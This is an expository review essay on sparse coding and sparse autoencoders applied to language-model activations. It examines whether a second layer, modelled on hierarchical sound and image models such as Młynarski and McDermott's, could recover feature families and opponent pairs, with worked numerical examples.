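# Can a second layer over sparse-autoencoder features recover feature families and opponent pairs in language models?

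## Sparse codes, sparse autoencoders and the dependencies they leave

Sparse coding describes a signal, such as a patch of an image or a short stretch of sound, as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. An algorithm learns the elements from a collection of signals, adjusting them until a few are enough to describe each signal. Vision scientists worked on the method in the 1990s as an account of how the brain encodes images. Since about 2023, researchers have applied a close relative, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to the internal activity of language models.

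In dictionaries learned from natural images and sounds, some elements tend to appear together and others hardly ever do, so researchers added a second layer to their models to learn these patterns. An SAE supplies the same kind of first layer for a language model. Whether a second layer would find comparable groupings depends on what the SAE computes, which dependencies remain among its features, and what counts as a feature family or an opponent pair.

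### Sparse coding

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field fitted 192 dictionary elements to 16-by-16-pixel patches from photographs of natural scenes. They wanted a weighted sum of the elements to resemble each patch, with few nonzero weights. Most of the resulting elements were oriented patterns confined to a small part of the patch, much like those that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex.

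Write $x_i$ for a signal, $D$ for a matrix whose columns are the dictionary elements, and $z_i$ for the list of coefficients, the strengths with which the elements enter the sum. Sparse coding then solves

$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_N}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert x_i - D z_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_{ij}|\Big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, here the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (the L1 norm). The number $\lambda$ sets how much error one accepts for a sparser code. Olshausen and Field also tried two other penalties, with similar results. The elements need a fixed length, because otherwise the algorithm could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the elements and shrinking the coefficients.

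*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examines the case where a dictionary has more elements than the signal has dimensions. Many lists of coefficients then give the same sum, and the sparsity penalty selects among them.

Some models also require every coefficient to be zero or positive. Młynarski and McDermott (2017), in *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics*, did this in the first layer of their model of natural sounds, where a coefficient gives the strength of a short pattern of frequencies at a given moment. Each pattern is then either absent or present to some degree, and the penalty is the sum of the coefficients. This non-negative version is the closest to an SAE.

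### The sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long vector of numbers, called its activations. The individual numbers often have no clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite the activations as sparse sums of directions, hoping that each direction would have a single meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) took the same approach at about the same time.

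An SAE has two parts. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they are

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and replaces every negative result with zero, which is what ReLU means. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE's dictionary. The latent fires when its entry is positive. The decoder, on the right, adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ in proportion to those entries. A latent's column is its decoder direction. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to solve

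$$\min\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j z_{ij}\Big),\qquad z_i=\text{encoder}(x_i).$$

Apart from the offset, this is non-negative sparse coding with the extra condition that the encoder produces the coefficients. Dorrell (2026) describes the relation this way in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. Sparse coding searches for the best coefficients separately for each signal, while an SAE computes them in a single pass, so they may not be the best ones. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE, which needs less compute, partly because it could handle 8 billion training activations. They also worried that a stronger search might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

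The L1 penalty also pushes the strength of every active latent towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoided this with the TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. The objective is then only the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. They used this method to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

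### Why a first layer leaves structure behind

The sparsity penalty has a second reading, as a statement about probability. Minimising the sparse coding objective amounts to finding the most probable coefficients under a prior, an assumption about how likely each list of coefficients is before one looks at the signal. For the L1 penalty on non-negative coefficients the prior has the form

$$p(z)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_j z_j\Big)=\prod_j \exp(-\lambda z_j).$$

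Because this prior is a product of separate factors, it treats latents as independent, so the firing of one gives no information about any other. Latents for flour, ovens and baking incur the same penalty as equally strong latents for flour, tort law and basketball. TopK differs a little because it keeps only a fixed number of latents active, so one can displace another, but its objective also has no term for which latents fire together.

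The penalty is also summed over tokens, so it assumes the same independence between positions in a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives this assumption and compares it with activations from two language models, where the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about vision models. Neighbouring patches of an image have related activations, but shuffling the patches does not change the SAE's objective.

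The coefficients of a sparse code can be dependent even when the model assumes they are independent, because if two features occur together in the data, a good reconstruction will often need both. Olshausen and Field ended their 1996 article by asking whether the remaining statistical dependences in natural images could explain the more complex responses found at later stages of the visual pathway. Second layers are meant to model those dependences.

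Some dependencies between features do not show up in statistics over a whole corpus. Młynarski and McDermott observed that their sound features were roughly independent across the training set but still depended on one another within particular sounds. For example, a spoken vowel with a wavering pitch activates many harmonic patterns that rise and fall together while it lasts.

The same can happen in text. The table below gives invented counts for two imaginary latents in a corpus that is half contracts and half news. One latent fires in sentences that state an obligation, and the other fires in sentences that name a person. The last column gives the number of joint firings expected if the two latents fired independently, which is the product of their separate counts divided by the number of tokens.

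| Text | Tokens | Obligation fires | Person fires | Both fire | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 5,000 | 800 | 200 | 68 | 32 |
| News | 5,000 | 200 | 800 | 32 | 32 |
| Whole corpus | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Over the whole corpus, the two latents look independent. In contracts, they fire together more than twice as often as expected by chance, perhaps because a contract names the person who owes something. This link does not show up in the whole corpus because obligations are more common in contracts, while people are more common in news. That separation alone would reduce the joint firings to 64, but the 36 extra ones in contracts bring the total to exactly the 100 expected if the latents were independent.

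Conversely, two latents that are unrelated within every kind of text will look correlated across the corpus if both fire mainly in contracts. Correlations computed over all tokens therefore mix links between features with differences between texts. A second layer that accounts for context can, in principle, separate the two.

### Families, splitting and absorption

A feature family is a set of first-layer features that belong together by a stated criterion, and different criteria can give different families. Bricken and colleagues' SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three, one that fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. The base64 latents have similar decoder directions, so they form a family by that criterion. The letter and digit latents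 also belong together if the criterion is firing in the same document, but not if it is firing on the same token.

The change from one base64 latent to three is an example of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent already covers the case. For example, a latent for words that start with S may stay at zero on "short" because "short" has its own latent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs, and found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

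A larger dictionary can replace features that fire together with features that exclude each other. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so "blue" and "square" would both fire on a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one per combination, of which only one fires at a time. A second layer would therefore find different dependencies in the two dictionaries, even though the data are the same.

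### Three senses of "opponent pair"

Two latents can be opposed by direction, by mutual exclusion or by their weights in a second layer, and a pair opposed in one of these ways need not be opposed in the others.

Two latents are opposed by direction, or antipodal, when their decoder directions point in nearly opposite ways. Suppose a language model represented formality along a single line. Because latents cannot be negative, an SAE might use one latent for formal text and another, pointing the opposite way, for casual text. Dorrell discusses antipodal pairs that Sun and colleagues found in SAEs for Gemma 2, among latents that fire on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs.

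Two latents are mutually exclusive when they fire together less often than expected from their separate firing rates. Within base64 text, the letter latent and the digit latent are an example, since they respond mostly to different tokens. Their directions are similar, so latents can exclude each other without being antipodal. Exclusion is hard to detect among rare features. If these two latents each fired on one token in a thousand and were independent, only one joint firing would be expected in a million tokens, so finding none would be weak evidence of exclusion.

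Opposition by weight requires a second layer. A second-layer unit can have positive weights on some latents and negative weights on others, so that when the unit's activity rises, the first set is more likely to be strong and the second is more likely to be weak. Młynarski and McDermott found units of this type for sound. A counterpart for text might have positive weights on latents for spoken dialogue and negative weights on latents for citations of statutes. The decoder directions of the two sets could well be at right angles. Both sets could still be active on the same text, such as a trial transcript, because the weights only shift probabilities.

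The one firm link between these senses is that the best sparse code never uses two latents with exactly opposite directions at once. Suppose two such latents have strengths of 5 and 2. Strengths of 3 and 0 add up to the same vector and reduce the L1 penalty from 7 to 3. An SAE's encoder computes each latent separately, so it may not find the best code.

Features can exclude each other without pointing in opposite directions. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, fitted six elements with non-negative coefficients to the colours of natural images and obtained red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. Red excluded green and blue excluded yellow, although neither pair lay on a straight line through the origin. The model's prior treated the coefficients as independent, so the exclusion came from the data combined with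 the search for the sparsest code.

Belsten and colleagues then replaced that search with a simpler rule, which projects each colour onto each element and sets negative results to zero. Under this rule, some colours activated both the red and green units. A ReLU encoder also applies a linear map and sets negative results to zero, but it has its own weights and offsets, which training can adjust to reduce the overlap. So whether two SAE latents exclude each other may depend on the encoder as well as the text.

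### What a second layer can take as input

A second layer can work from activation strengths, on/off firing patterns or decoder directions. The strengths form a large table, mostly zeros, with one row per token and one column per latent. The second layer of Młynarski and McDermott's sound model takes first-layer coefficients in this form. It is a magnitude model, which predicts how large each coefficient is likely to be but not its exact value.

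Replacing every positive strength with a one gives an on/off pattern. The counts for contracts and news above use these patterns. The replacement loses the difference between a weak feature and a strong one, but it makes latents with very different typical strengths comparable, and the shrinkage from the L1 penalty matters less.

Decoder directions can be analyzed without running any text, because they are fixed once training ends. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". Directions are enough to identify latents that are antipodal or share a component, but they don't show when a latent fires. The obligation and person latents have the same directions in contracts and in news, so a method that uses only directions could not discover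 that they fire together in one but not the other.

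## A two-layer model of natural sounds that learned groups and opponents

Młynarski and McDermott looked for patterns in natural sounds that neurons in the auditory cortex might respond to. Because people have few intuitions about these patterns, they trained a statistical model to learn them from unlabeled recordings. The model's first layer learns features, which are short elementary sounds, and the second learns which features become stronger or weaker together. Some second-layer units grouped similar features, while others contrasted one group of features with another.

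### The first layer

The model's input is a cochleagram, a table of how much energy a sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Młynarski and McDermott used 65 bands between 200 Hz and 8 kHz, spaced roughly as in the inner ear, and sampled each band 320 times a second.

They described each cochleagram as a sum of 128 features. A feature is itself a small piece of cochleagram, 203 milliseconds long and covering all 65 bands, and it can occur at any moment. If $\phi_{i,f}(\tau)$ is the energy of feature $i$ in band $f$ at a delay of $\tau$, and the coefficient $s_{i,t}$ is the strength with which the feature enters at time $t$, then the reconstruction is

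$$\hat{x}_{t,f}=\sum_{i=1}^{128}\sum_{\tau}\phi_{i,f}(\tau)\,s_{i,t-\tau}.$$

A code of this form is convolutional, meaning it can use the same feature at any point in an excerpt. Otherwise, the dictionary would need separate elements for a click at the start and the same click in the middle.

The prior on the non-negative coefficients is again exponential, now with an explicit scale $\lambda$:

$$p(s\mid\lambda)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\exp\Big(-\frac{s}{\lambda}\Big).$$

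The scale is also the average of the distribution. Nearly all coefficients are close to zero when the scale is small, and strong coefficients become common as it grows. The sparsity penalty per unit of coefficient is $1/\lambda_i$, so $\lambda$ now stands for the inverse of the penalty weight in sparse coding. In the first layer every scale equals 1, so the penalty per unit is the same for all features at all times.

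At each of 200,000 training steps, Młynarski and McDermott drew a random 403-millisecond excerpt. They picked the 1,024 combinations of feature and time, out of about 16,500, that best matched the excerpt. They searched for the best coefficients for those combinations and kept all the others at zero. They then adjusted the features to reduce the remaining error and rescaled them to unit length.

They did this separately for TIMIT, a database of speech, and for a collection that combined animal calls with environmental sounds such as footsteps, breaking twigs, wind and flowing water. Both gave features for single harmonics and clicks. Speech also gave frequency sweeps and harmonic stacks, which are sets of evenly spaced frequencies that sound together, as in a vowel. The environmental collection gave no stacks, but it gave hisses and other noise-like features.

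### What the coefficients still had in common

Młynarski and McDermott used cross-correlations to measure how features depend on one another within particular sounds. A cross-correlation shows whether one feature's coefficient tends to be high at the same time as another's, or shortly before or after. The cross-correlations between the four most active features were flat for white noise but not for an owl's call, a hammer blow or a snippet of speech, and their shape differed from sound to sound.

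A second regularity appeared when a sound was repeated. When the same speaker said "one" twice, the coefficients followed the same overall course but differed in detail. The same was true of two recordings of water pouring into a cup. Młynarski and McDermott therefore treated the coefficients as random draws from a distribution whose scale changes over time. Two utterances of "one" would then share the same scales, and their differences would come from the draws.

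### The second layer

The second layer gives each feature its own scale at each moment and builds these scales from the activities of a few units. For a single moment, leaving delays aside,

$$\log\lambda_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j+\rho_i.$$

Here $v_j$ is the activity of unit $j$, which can be positive or negative but is usually close to zero. $B_{ij}$ is the unit's weight on feature $i$, and the bias $\rho_i$ sets the feature's scale when all units are at zero. Because the sum gives the logarithm of the scale, the scale is always positive and each unit multiplies it by some factor. A unit with an activity of 1 multiplies the scale by $e\approx2.72$ if its weight is 1 and divides it by $e$ if its weight is −1. In the full model each weight is a short time course, so a unit can raise one feature's scale first and another's slightly later.

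As in sparse coding, the best activities and weights are the most probable ones, which minimise the negative logarithm of the probability. For one coefficient, the exponential distribution gives

$$-\log p(s\mid\lambda)=\frac{s}{\lambda}+\log\lambda.$$

The activities have a sparse prior proportional to $\exp(-\alpha|v|)$, which adds $\alpha|v|$ to the cost, and a prior of the same form on the weights adds $\beta|B|$. Summed over features, units and times, the cost is

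$$E=\sum_{i,t}\Big(\frac{s_{i,t}}{\lambda_{i,t}}+\log\lambda_{i,t}\Big)+\alpha\sum_{j,t}|v_{j,t}|+\beta\sum|B|.$$

The term $s/\lambda$ is large when a coefficient is much larger than its scale. Minimising this term alone would make every scale enormous, but $\log\lambda$ prevents that because it increases with the scale. The derivative of their sum with respect to $\lambda$ is $-s/\lambda^2+1/\lambda$, which is zero at $\lambda=s$, so the sum is smallest when the scale equals the coefficient. For a coefficient of 3, for example, the sum is 3 at a scale of 1, about 2.10 at a scale of 3 and about 2.60 at a scale of 10.

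The other two terms keep the scales from copying their coefficients; if they all did, the second layer would learn nothing. The penalty $\alpha$ keeps most units at zero at any time, so the active ones have to account for many coefficients at once. The penalty $\beta$ keeps most weights small, so each unit affects a limited set of features. Młynarski and McDermott found that training did not converge without a penalty on the weights.

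When a coefficient is exactly zero, its first term vanishes and $\log\lambda$ keeps falling as the scale shrinks, without reaching a minimum. Only the penalties on activities and weights then stop the scale from collapsing. SAE latents are zero on most tokens, so anyone who fits this model to them has to deal with this problem.

### A unit with three weights

Suppose a unit has weights of 1, 1 and −1 on three features, all biases are zero, and the features' coefficients are 3, 2 and 0.1. When the unit's activity is 0, every scale is 1, so $\log\lambda$ is zero and the penalty on each coefficient equals its value. The table compares this case with an activity of 1.

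| Feature | Weight | Coefficient | Cost at $v=0$ | Scale at $v=1$ | $s/\lambda$ | $\log\lambda$ | Cost at $v=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.72 | 1.10 | 1 | 2.10 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.72 | 0.74 | 1 | 1.74 |
| C | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | −1 | −0.73 |
| Total | | | 5.1 | | | | 3.11 |

Switching the unit on lowers the loss by about 1.99, before the sparsity penalty $\alpha$ is added. If the unit could only be 0 or 1, it would switch on whenever $\alpha$ was below 1.99. Feature C accounts for 0.83 of the reduction, nearly as much as feature A, even though C is almost inactive. It contributes this much because the unit correctly predicts that C will be weak.

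The activity can also take values between 0 and 1, which makes the unit easier to activate. As $v$ rises from zero, the data cost at first falls at the rate

$$\sum_i B_i\Big(\frac{s_i}{\lambda_i}-1\Big)=2+1+0.9=3.9,$$

where the three numbers belong to A, B and C. The unit therefore leaves zero at any price below 3.9. At a price of 2, an activity of 1 would cost slightly more than staying at zero, but the best activity is about 0.46. At a price of 1 it is about 0.81.

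In the same formula, a coefficient far above its scale can contribute any amount, because $s_i/\lambda_i$ has no upper limit, while a silent feature can contribute at most the size of its weight. An opponent unit therefore responds mainly to the features that are present.

The unit can also describe the reversed pattern, using a negative activity. For coefficients of 0.1, 0.1 and 3, the data term falls from 3.2 at zero activity to about 0.65 at −1. When all three features are strong, with coefficients of 3, 2 and 3, the data term rises from 8 at zero to about 11 at an activity of 1 and nearly 14 at −1. The unit then stays at zero if the penalty on activity is above 1. One signed activity can therefore describe either pattern, but other units have to describe a mixture of the two.

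### Why the model predicts magnitudes

In pilot experiments, Młynarski and McDermott also tried a simpler second layer, an ordinary convolutional sparse code applied directly to the first layer's coefficients. They report only that it "did not produce comparable results", so it is hard to know how much structure the simpler version missed or whether other settings would have helped. The equations suggest some reasons for the failure.

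An ordinary sparse code has to reproduce the exact coefficients. Suppose the sound in the table occurs again with coefficients of 2, 4 and 0.2. In the magnitude model, an activity of 1 lowers the data cost from 6.2 to about 3.75, so the same activity suits both occurrences. An ordinary sparse code with an element that adds equal amounts to A and B would need an activity of 2.5 the first time and 3 the second. The squared errors on A and B would still total 0.5 the first time and 2 the second, and the code would need more units to remove them, even though they only reflect variation between repetitions.

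Negative weights also work differently. In an ordinary sparse code, a negative weight subtracts from the predicted coefficient. If the feature is silent and nothing else has raised its prediction, the prediction falls below zero, which is worse than predicting zero. Marking a feature as absent therefore does little to improve the fit. In the magnitude model, a negative weight lowers the feature's scale below its resting level, which improves the fit when the feature is silent, as it did for C in the table.

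Shan, Zhang and Cottrell (2006) addressed a related problem with images in *Recursive ICA*. They first applied independent component analysis (ICA), which finds linear features whose outputs are as independent as possible. Because ICA is linear, it leaves nonlinear dependencies between the outputs, and applying it again to the same outputs would not find them. For example, two outputs can be uncorrelated because their signs agree as often as they differ, yet still tend to be large in magnitude at the same time. Shan and colleagues therefore took the absolute values of the outputs, transformed them to follow a normal distribution, and applied ICA again.

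The sound model discards the exact strengths of its coefficients rather than their signs, since the coefficients are never negative. Its scales have the same role as the variances in several earlier models of images. SAE latents are also never negative, but it is unclear whether their exact strengths vary in the same uninformative way. If a latent's strength carried meaning of its own, a magnitude model would lose some of that meaning.

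### Training and a test with known units

Młynarski and McDermott finished training the first layer before starting the second, which had 100 units. They trained the second layer for 200,000 steps, as they had the first, but used 528-millisecond excerpts. Pilot runs with other numbers of features and units gave similar results.

The layers were separate, so the second could not influence the coefficients it received. In principle, the scales could feed back into the first layer. A unit for vowels could then lower the penalty on harmonic features during a vowel, and the first layer would use them more readily. Młynarski and McDermott did not do this, so their second layer describes a code that was computed as if the scales were constant. A second layer over a finished SAE would have the same limitation.

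The paper's main text and appendix treat the bias $\rho_i$ differently, which could mislead someone reusing the procedure. The main text sets $\rho_i$ to the feature's average coefficient, but the bias sits inside an exponential, so a feature with an average of 0.05 would have a resting scale of about 1.05, roughly twenty times too large. The gradients in the appendix instead multiply the exponential by a resting scale, which is equivalent to setting $\rho_i$ to the logarithm of the average. This gives a resting scale of 0.05, presumably the intended value.

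To test the learning algorithm, they designed nine second-layer units, three of them opponent, and generated artificial coefficients from them. After 1,500 steps, the algorithm had recovered all nine, though their order and signs could differ from the originals and some were shifted in time. The data could not determine the signs, because reversing both a unit's weights and its activity leaves every scale unchanged. The test confirms that the algorithm can find opponent units in data that follow the model's assumptions. A test on data without opponent units would have shown whether the algorithm produces them anyway.

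### Groups and opponents in the trained model

Each second-layer unit in the trained model was one of two types. In a same-sign unit, all the sizeable weights had the same sign. One such unit raised the scales of many high-frequency features together, and another did the same for low-frequency features. An opponent unit had sizeable weights of both signs; one, for example, raised the scales of clicks and lowered the scale of a harmonic feature. Some units involved only a few features and others dozens. Młynarski and McDermott found opponent units in both collections and describe them as a large subset, though they give no count.

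To test whether the features in a group were alike, they gave each feature four coordinates. Two locate its energy in time and frequency. The other two describe its modulation, which is how quickly the energy varies over time and across frequencies. A click's energy varies quickly over time, while a harmonic stack's varies quickly across frequencies. For each unit, they took the features whose weights exceeded 5 per cent of the largest weight and measured their spread along each coordinate.

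The features in same-sign units were less spread out than random groups of features. In opponent units, the features of each sign were also less spread out than random groups, but usually more spread out than the features in same-sign units. Pooling an opponent unit's positive and negative features gave a larger spread than either sign had alone. The two comparisons with random groups and the comparison with pooled features held for all four coordinates and both collections, with p-values below 0.05. So the features of each sign in an opponent unit resembled one another and differed from those of the opposite sign.

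The 5 per cent threshold makes the opponent category rather broad. A unit with twenty large positive weights and one negative weight at 6 per cent of the maximum would count as opponent. The averages therefore combine units that contrast two full groups with others that are nearly one-sided.

A unit's weights do not fully determine which sounds activate it, because its activity also depends on what the other units already explain. Młynarski and McDermott therefore encoded the whole training collection and, for each unit, picked the 25 excerpts with the strongest positive activity and the 25 with the strongest negative. One speech unit was positive when voicing began, as at the start of a vowel, and negative when voicing ended. Another appeared to separate speakers by gender. All 25 of its positive excerpts were vowels from male speakers, and 23 of its 25 negative excerpts were vowels from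 female speakers.

The first author produced the counts for the gender unit by listening to the excerpts. The difference was easy to hear, but the two sets of excerpts were mixed together in both the time-frequency and the modulation plots, so the four coordinates used in the spread tests can miss such a contrast. The two interpreted units also provide little evidence about the rest, since Młynarski and McDermott mention a natural interpretation only for some units and do not report how many.

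In a January 2017 version of the article, Młynarski and McDermott describe another speech unit, which was positive for vowels separated by silence and negative for vowels separated by high-frequency noise. In that version, they also measured how much each opponent unit's positive and negative excerpts overlapped. Units whose positive and negative excerpts were clearly separate were more common for environmental sounds than for speech, perhaps because environmental sounds are more varied.

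Extreme examples show only part of what a unit does, because a typical second-layer unit also had nonzero activity during many stretches of speech that seemed unrelated. Młynarski and McDermott compared each unit's 25 strongest excerpts with their average and found that second-layer units were much less selective than first-layer features. Recordings from the auditory cortex of cats show a similar difference between cortical layers. The lower selectivity follows from the model's design, since a second-layer unit can respond when any of its features is present. A label based on the top 25 excerpts may therefore be a poor description of the rest of the unit's activity.

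### Opposite weights and mutual exclusion

Młynarski and McDermott describe the patterns in opponent units as mutually exclusive, but they did not count how often features with opposite weights were active together. The January 2017 version states that such features are rarely active together in natural sounds, and the later one adds that this is "presumably" why they have opposite signs. The published abstract of *Learning Midlevel Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics* (Młynarski and McDermott, 2018) says that units group similar features, whereas the earlier abstracts said that they group features that occur together. The new wording is closer to what the spread tests measured.

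In the model, opposite weights only shift probabilities, and their effect on joint activity can be small. Once the activities of all units are fixed, the coefficients are independent draws. Suppose two features have weights of 1 and −1 on a single unit, with zero biases, and the unit is at 1 for 5 per cent of the time, at −1 for another 5 per cent and otherwise at zero. The average product of the two coefficients is then about 90 per cent of what it would be if they were independent. If both weights are 1, it is about 115 per cent. An analyst could easily miss an effect this small in statistics over the whole collection.

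A direct test would check whether features with large opposite weights exclude each other, both overall and while the unit is active. Młynarski and McDermott come close to this with cross-correlations for four units. For each unit, they averaged the cross-correlations of the four features with the largest weights over the 25 excerpts that produced its strongest positive responses, and found clear departures from zero. But excerpts chosen this way would be expected to share some pattern in their coefficients. A comparison on new recordings, or with coefficients shuffled to remove the dependencies between them, would have been stronger evidence.

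The tests also do not show how much adding the second layer improves the model's description of sound. One could test this by comparing the probability the model assigns to the coefficients of unfamiliar recordings with and without the second-layer units. Młynarski and McDermott do not report such a comparison, and the excerpts they selected come from the training data.

### Feature co-occurrence and human listeners

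A later experiment gave evidence that these statistics matter outside the model. In a noisy place, a listener has to work out which bits of sound come from the same source. Psychologists call this perceptual grouping. They had identified several cues for it, such as a common starting time, mostly by informal observation and with artificial sounds. Młynarski and McDermott (2019), in *Ecological origins of perceptual grouping principles in the auditory system*, asked whether the way features occur together in natural sounds predicts how people group them.

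In *Natural Sound Statistics Predict Auditory Grouping Principles*, a conference paper on the same work, Młynarski and McDermott (2018) learned 80 features from speech and musical instruments, using the same kind of non-negative convolutional code as before. Without adding a second layer, they took the moments when a given feature was in the top 5 per cent of its range and measured how active every other feature was, on average, at various delays. A pair counted as co-occurring if this average was above the other feature's usual level.

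On each trial, a listener heard two sounds, each combining a pair of features, and judged which one contained two sources. One pair came from the 10 per cent of pairs most likely to occur together, and the other from the least likely 10 per cent. Listeners reliably chose the unlikely pair. They did only slightly worse than at telling a recording of several talkers from a recording of one, which Młynarski and McDermott used as an upper limit. Listeners could not do the task when the pairs were chosen by how often features occur together in modulated noise instead of natural sounds.

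Listeners' judgements depended on the statistics of natural sounds. The noise condition makes it unlikely that they relied instead on some general property of the features that would lead a sparse code to pair them up or keep them apart in any signal. The experiment is also more direct evidence about opposition than the opponent units are, because it started from measurements of how often features occur together and showed that people hear rarely combined features as separate things. But it did not include any second-layer units, so it does not test whether the groups those units found match the groups people hear.

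Młynarski and McDermott then looked for simple properties that separate the likely pairs from the unlikely ones. They fitted a model that scores two features against four learned templates and predicts that features with similar scores will occur together. It classified 81 per cent of pairs correctly. One template roughly measured whether a feature's energy lay at high or low frequencies. Another responded to differences in starting or ending time and to misaligned harmonics, both established grouping cues. The remaining two compared modulation, separating tones from clicks, for instance. Researchers had not previously described this as a grouping cue, but the opponent unit for clicks and harmonics showed the same contrast.

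In their 2019 article, Młynarski and McDermott also report that listeners relied on each of these cues in proportion to how much it reveals about co-occurrence in natural sounds.

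## Second layers for images: pooling, variance patterns and pairwise links

The sound model's changing scales have precedents in models of natural images, where learned features also remain dependent. Researchers have tried several kinds of second layer on these features, which differ in what they take from the first layer and in whether their weights can be negative. The sign of the weights matters because a layer that can only make features rise and fall together finds families but cannot represent opponents.

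### Pooling squared coefficients

The simplest designs extend independent component analysis (ICA), whose coefficients can be positive or negative. An edge feature's coefficient might be positive when the bright side is on the left and negative when it is on the right. Many ICA methods force the coefficients to be uncorrelated, so a second layer that used only correlations would find nothing.

Suppose two features have coefficients (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) in four patches, and are both zero in four others. Their product averages zero, so the coefficients are uncorrelated. But each squared coefficient averages 2, and the product of the squares averages 8, twice the 4 expected if the features were independent.

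Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, explain this pattern with a scale shared by both coefficients. Let $s_1=\sigma z_1$ and $s_2=\sigma z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and $\sigma$ varies from patch to patch. The coefficients are then uncorrelated, but the covariance of their squares equals the variance of $\sigma^2$.

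Independent subspace analysis, a method that Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, introduced, divides the features into separate groups $S_q$. If the features stay orthogonal, the log-probability of a patch is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_q G\Big(\sum_{i\in S_q}s_i^2\Big),\qquad\text{for example with } G(y)=-\sqrt{y}.$$

With this $G$, coefficients of 3 and 4 give a penalty of 5 if the two features share a group and 7 if they don't. Training therefore tends to put features that are active together into the same group. On natural images, a group's combined response hardly depended on the exact position of the light and dark bands. Complex cells in the primary visual cortex respond similarly.

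Topographic ICA replaces the separate groups with overlapping ones. It places the features on a grid and gives each a scale

$$\sigma_i=\varphi\Big(\sum_k h(i,k)\,u_k\Big),$$

where the $u_k$ are independent, non-negative variables, $\varphi$ is a monotonic function, and $h(i,k)$ is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The researcher fixes $h$ in advance. Training determines which feature goes where.

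Hyvärinen and colleagues fitted the model to 50,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, after reducing them to 160 dimensions. The features resembled those of ordinary ICA, but similar ones lay side by side on the grid. With neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 features, the fineness of a feature's pattern strongly influenced its place. With 5 by 5, orientation and position mattered more. A neighbourhood of only five features gave a weak ordering. The data determine what neighbouring features have in common, but the grouping also depends on the neighbourhood size the researcher chose.

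Neither method can represent opponents. In topographic ICA, a rise in any $u_k$ moves the scales of all its neighbours in the same direction. Hyvärinen and colleagues only conjecture that the squares of neighbouring coefficients must then have a positive covariance. Most of this follows from a standard inequality: two quantities that change in the same direction with each of several independent variables cannot have a negative covariance. If two features occur together less often than chance, the best the model can do is place them far apart, where it treats them as independent.

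Squaring also removes the difference between an edge and the same edge with light and dark swapped. A dictionary with non-negative coefficients would represent the two edges as an antipodal pair.

### Patterns of variance

Karklin and Lewicki (2005), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Learning Nonlinear Statistical Regularities*, let the second layer learn weights of either sign. Their rule for the scales is

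$$\log\frac{\lambda_i}{c_i}=\sum_j B_{ij}v_j,$$

where the constant $c_i$ makes the variance of coefficient $i$ equal to 1 when all the units $v_j$ are at zero. The sound model uses the same rule, with a bias for each feature and weights that extend over time. Because the coefficients here can be negative, each has a symmetric distribution around zero, and the cost is

$$\sum_i\left(\log\lambda_i+\left|\frac{s_i}{\lambda_i}\right|^{q_i}\right)+\text{a sparsity penalty on }v,$$

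with an exponent $q_i$ that sets how heavy the distribution's tails are. Karklin and Lewicki point out that subspace analysis and topographic ICA are restricted versions of this model, with weights chosen in advance.

They trained 400 features on 20-by-20-pixel patches from ten photographs, and then 100 second-layer units on the features' coefficients. Most units described the location, orientation or fineness of the patterns in a patch. For example, the sign of one unit showed whether the contrast was in the top or bottom half. Some units had no obvious organisation. On scanned newspapers, several units together encoded the position of a line of text.

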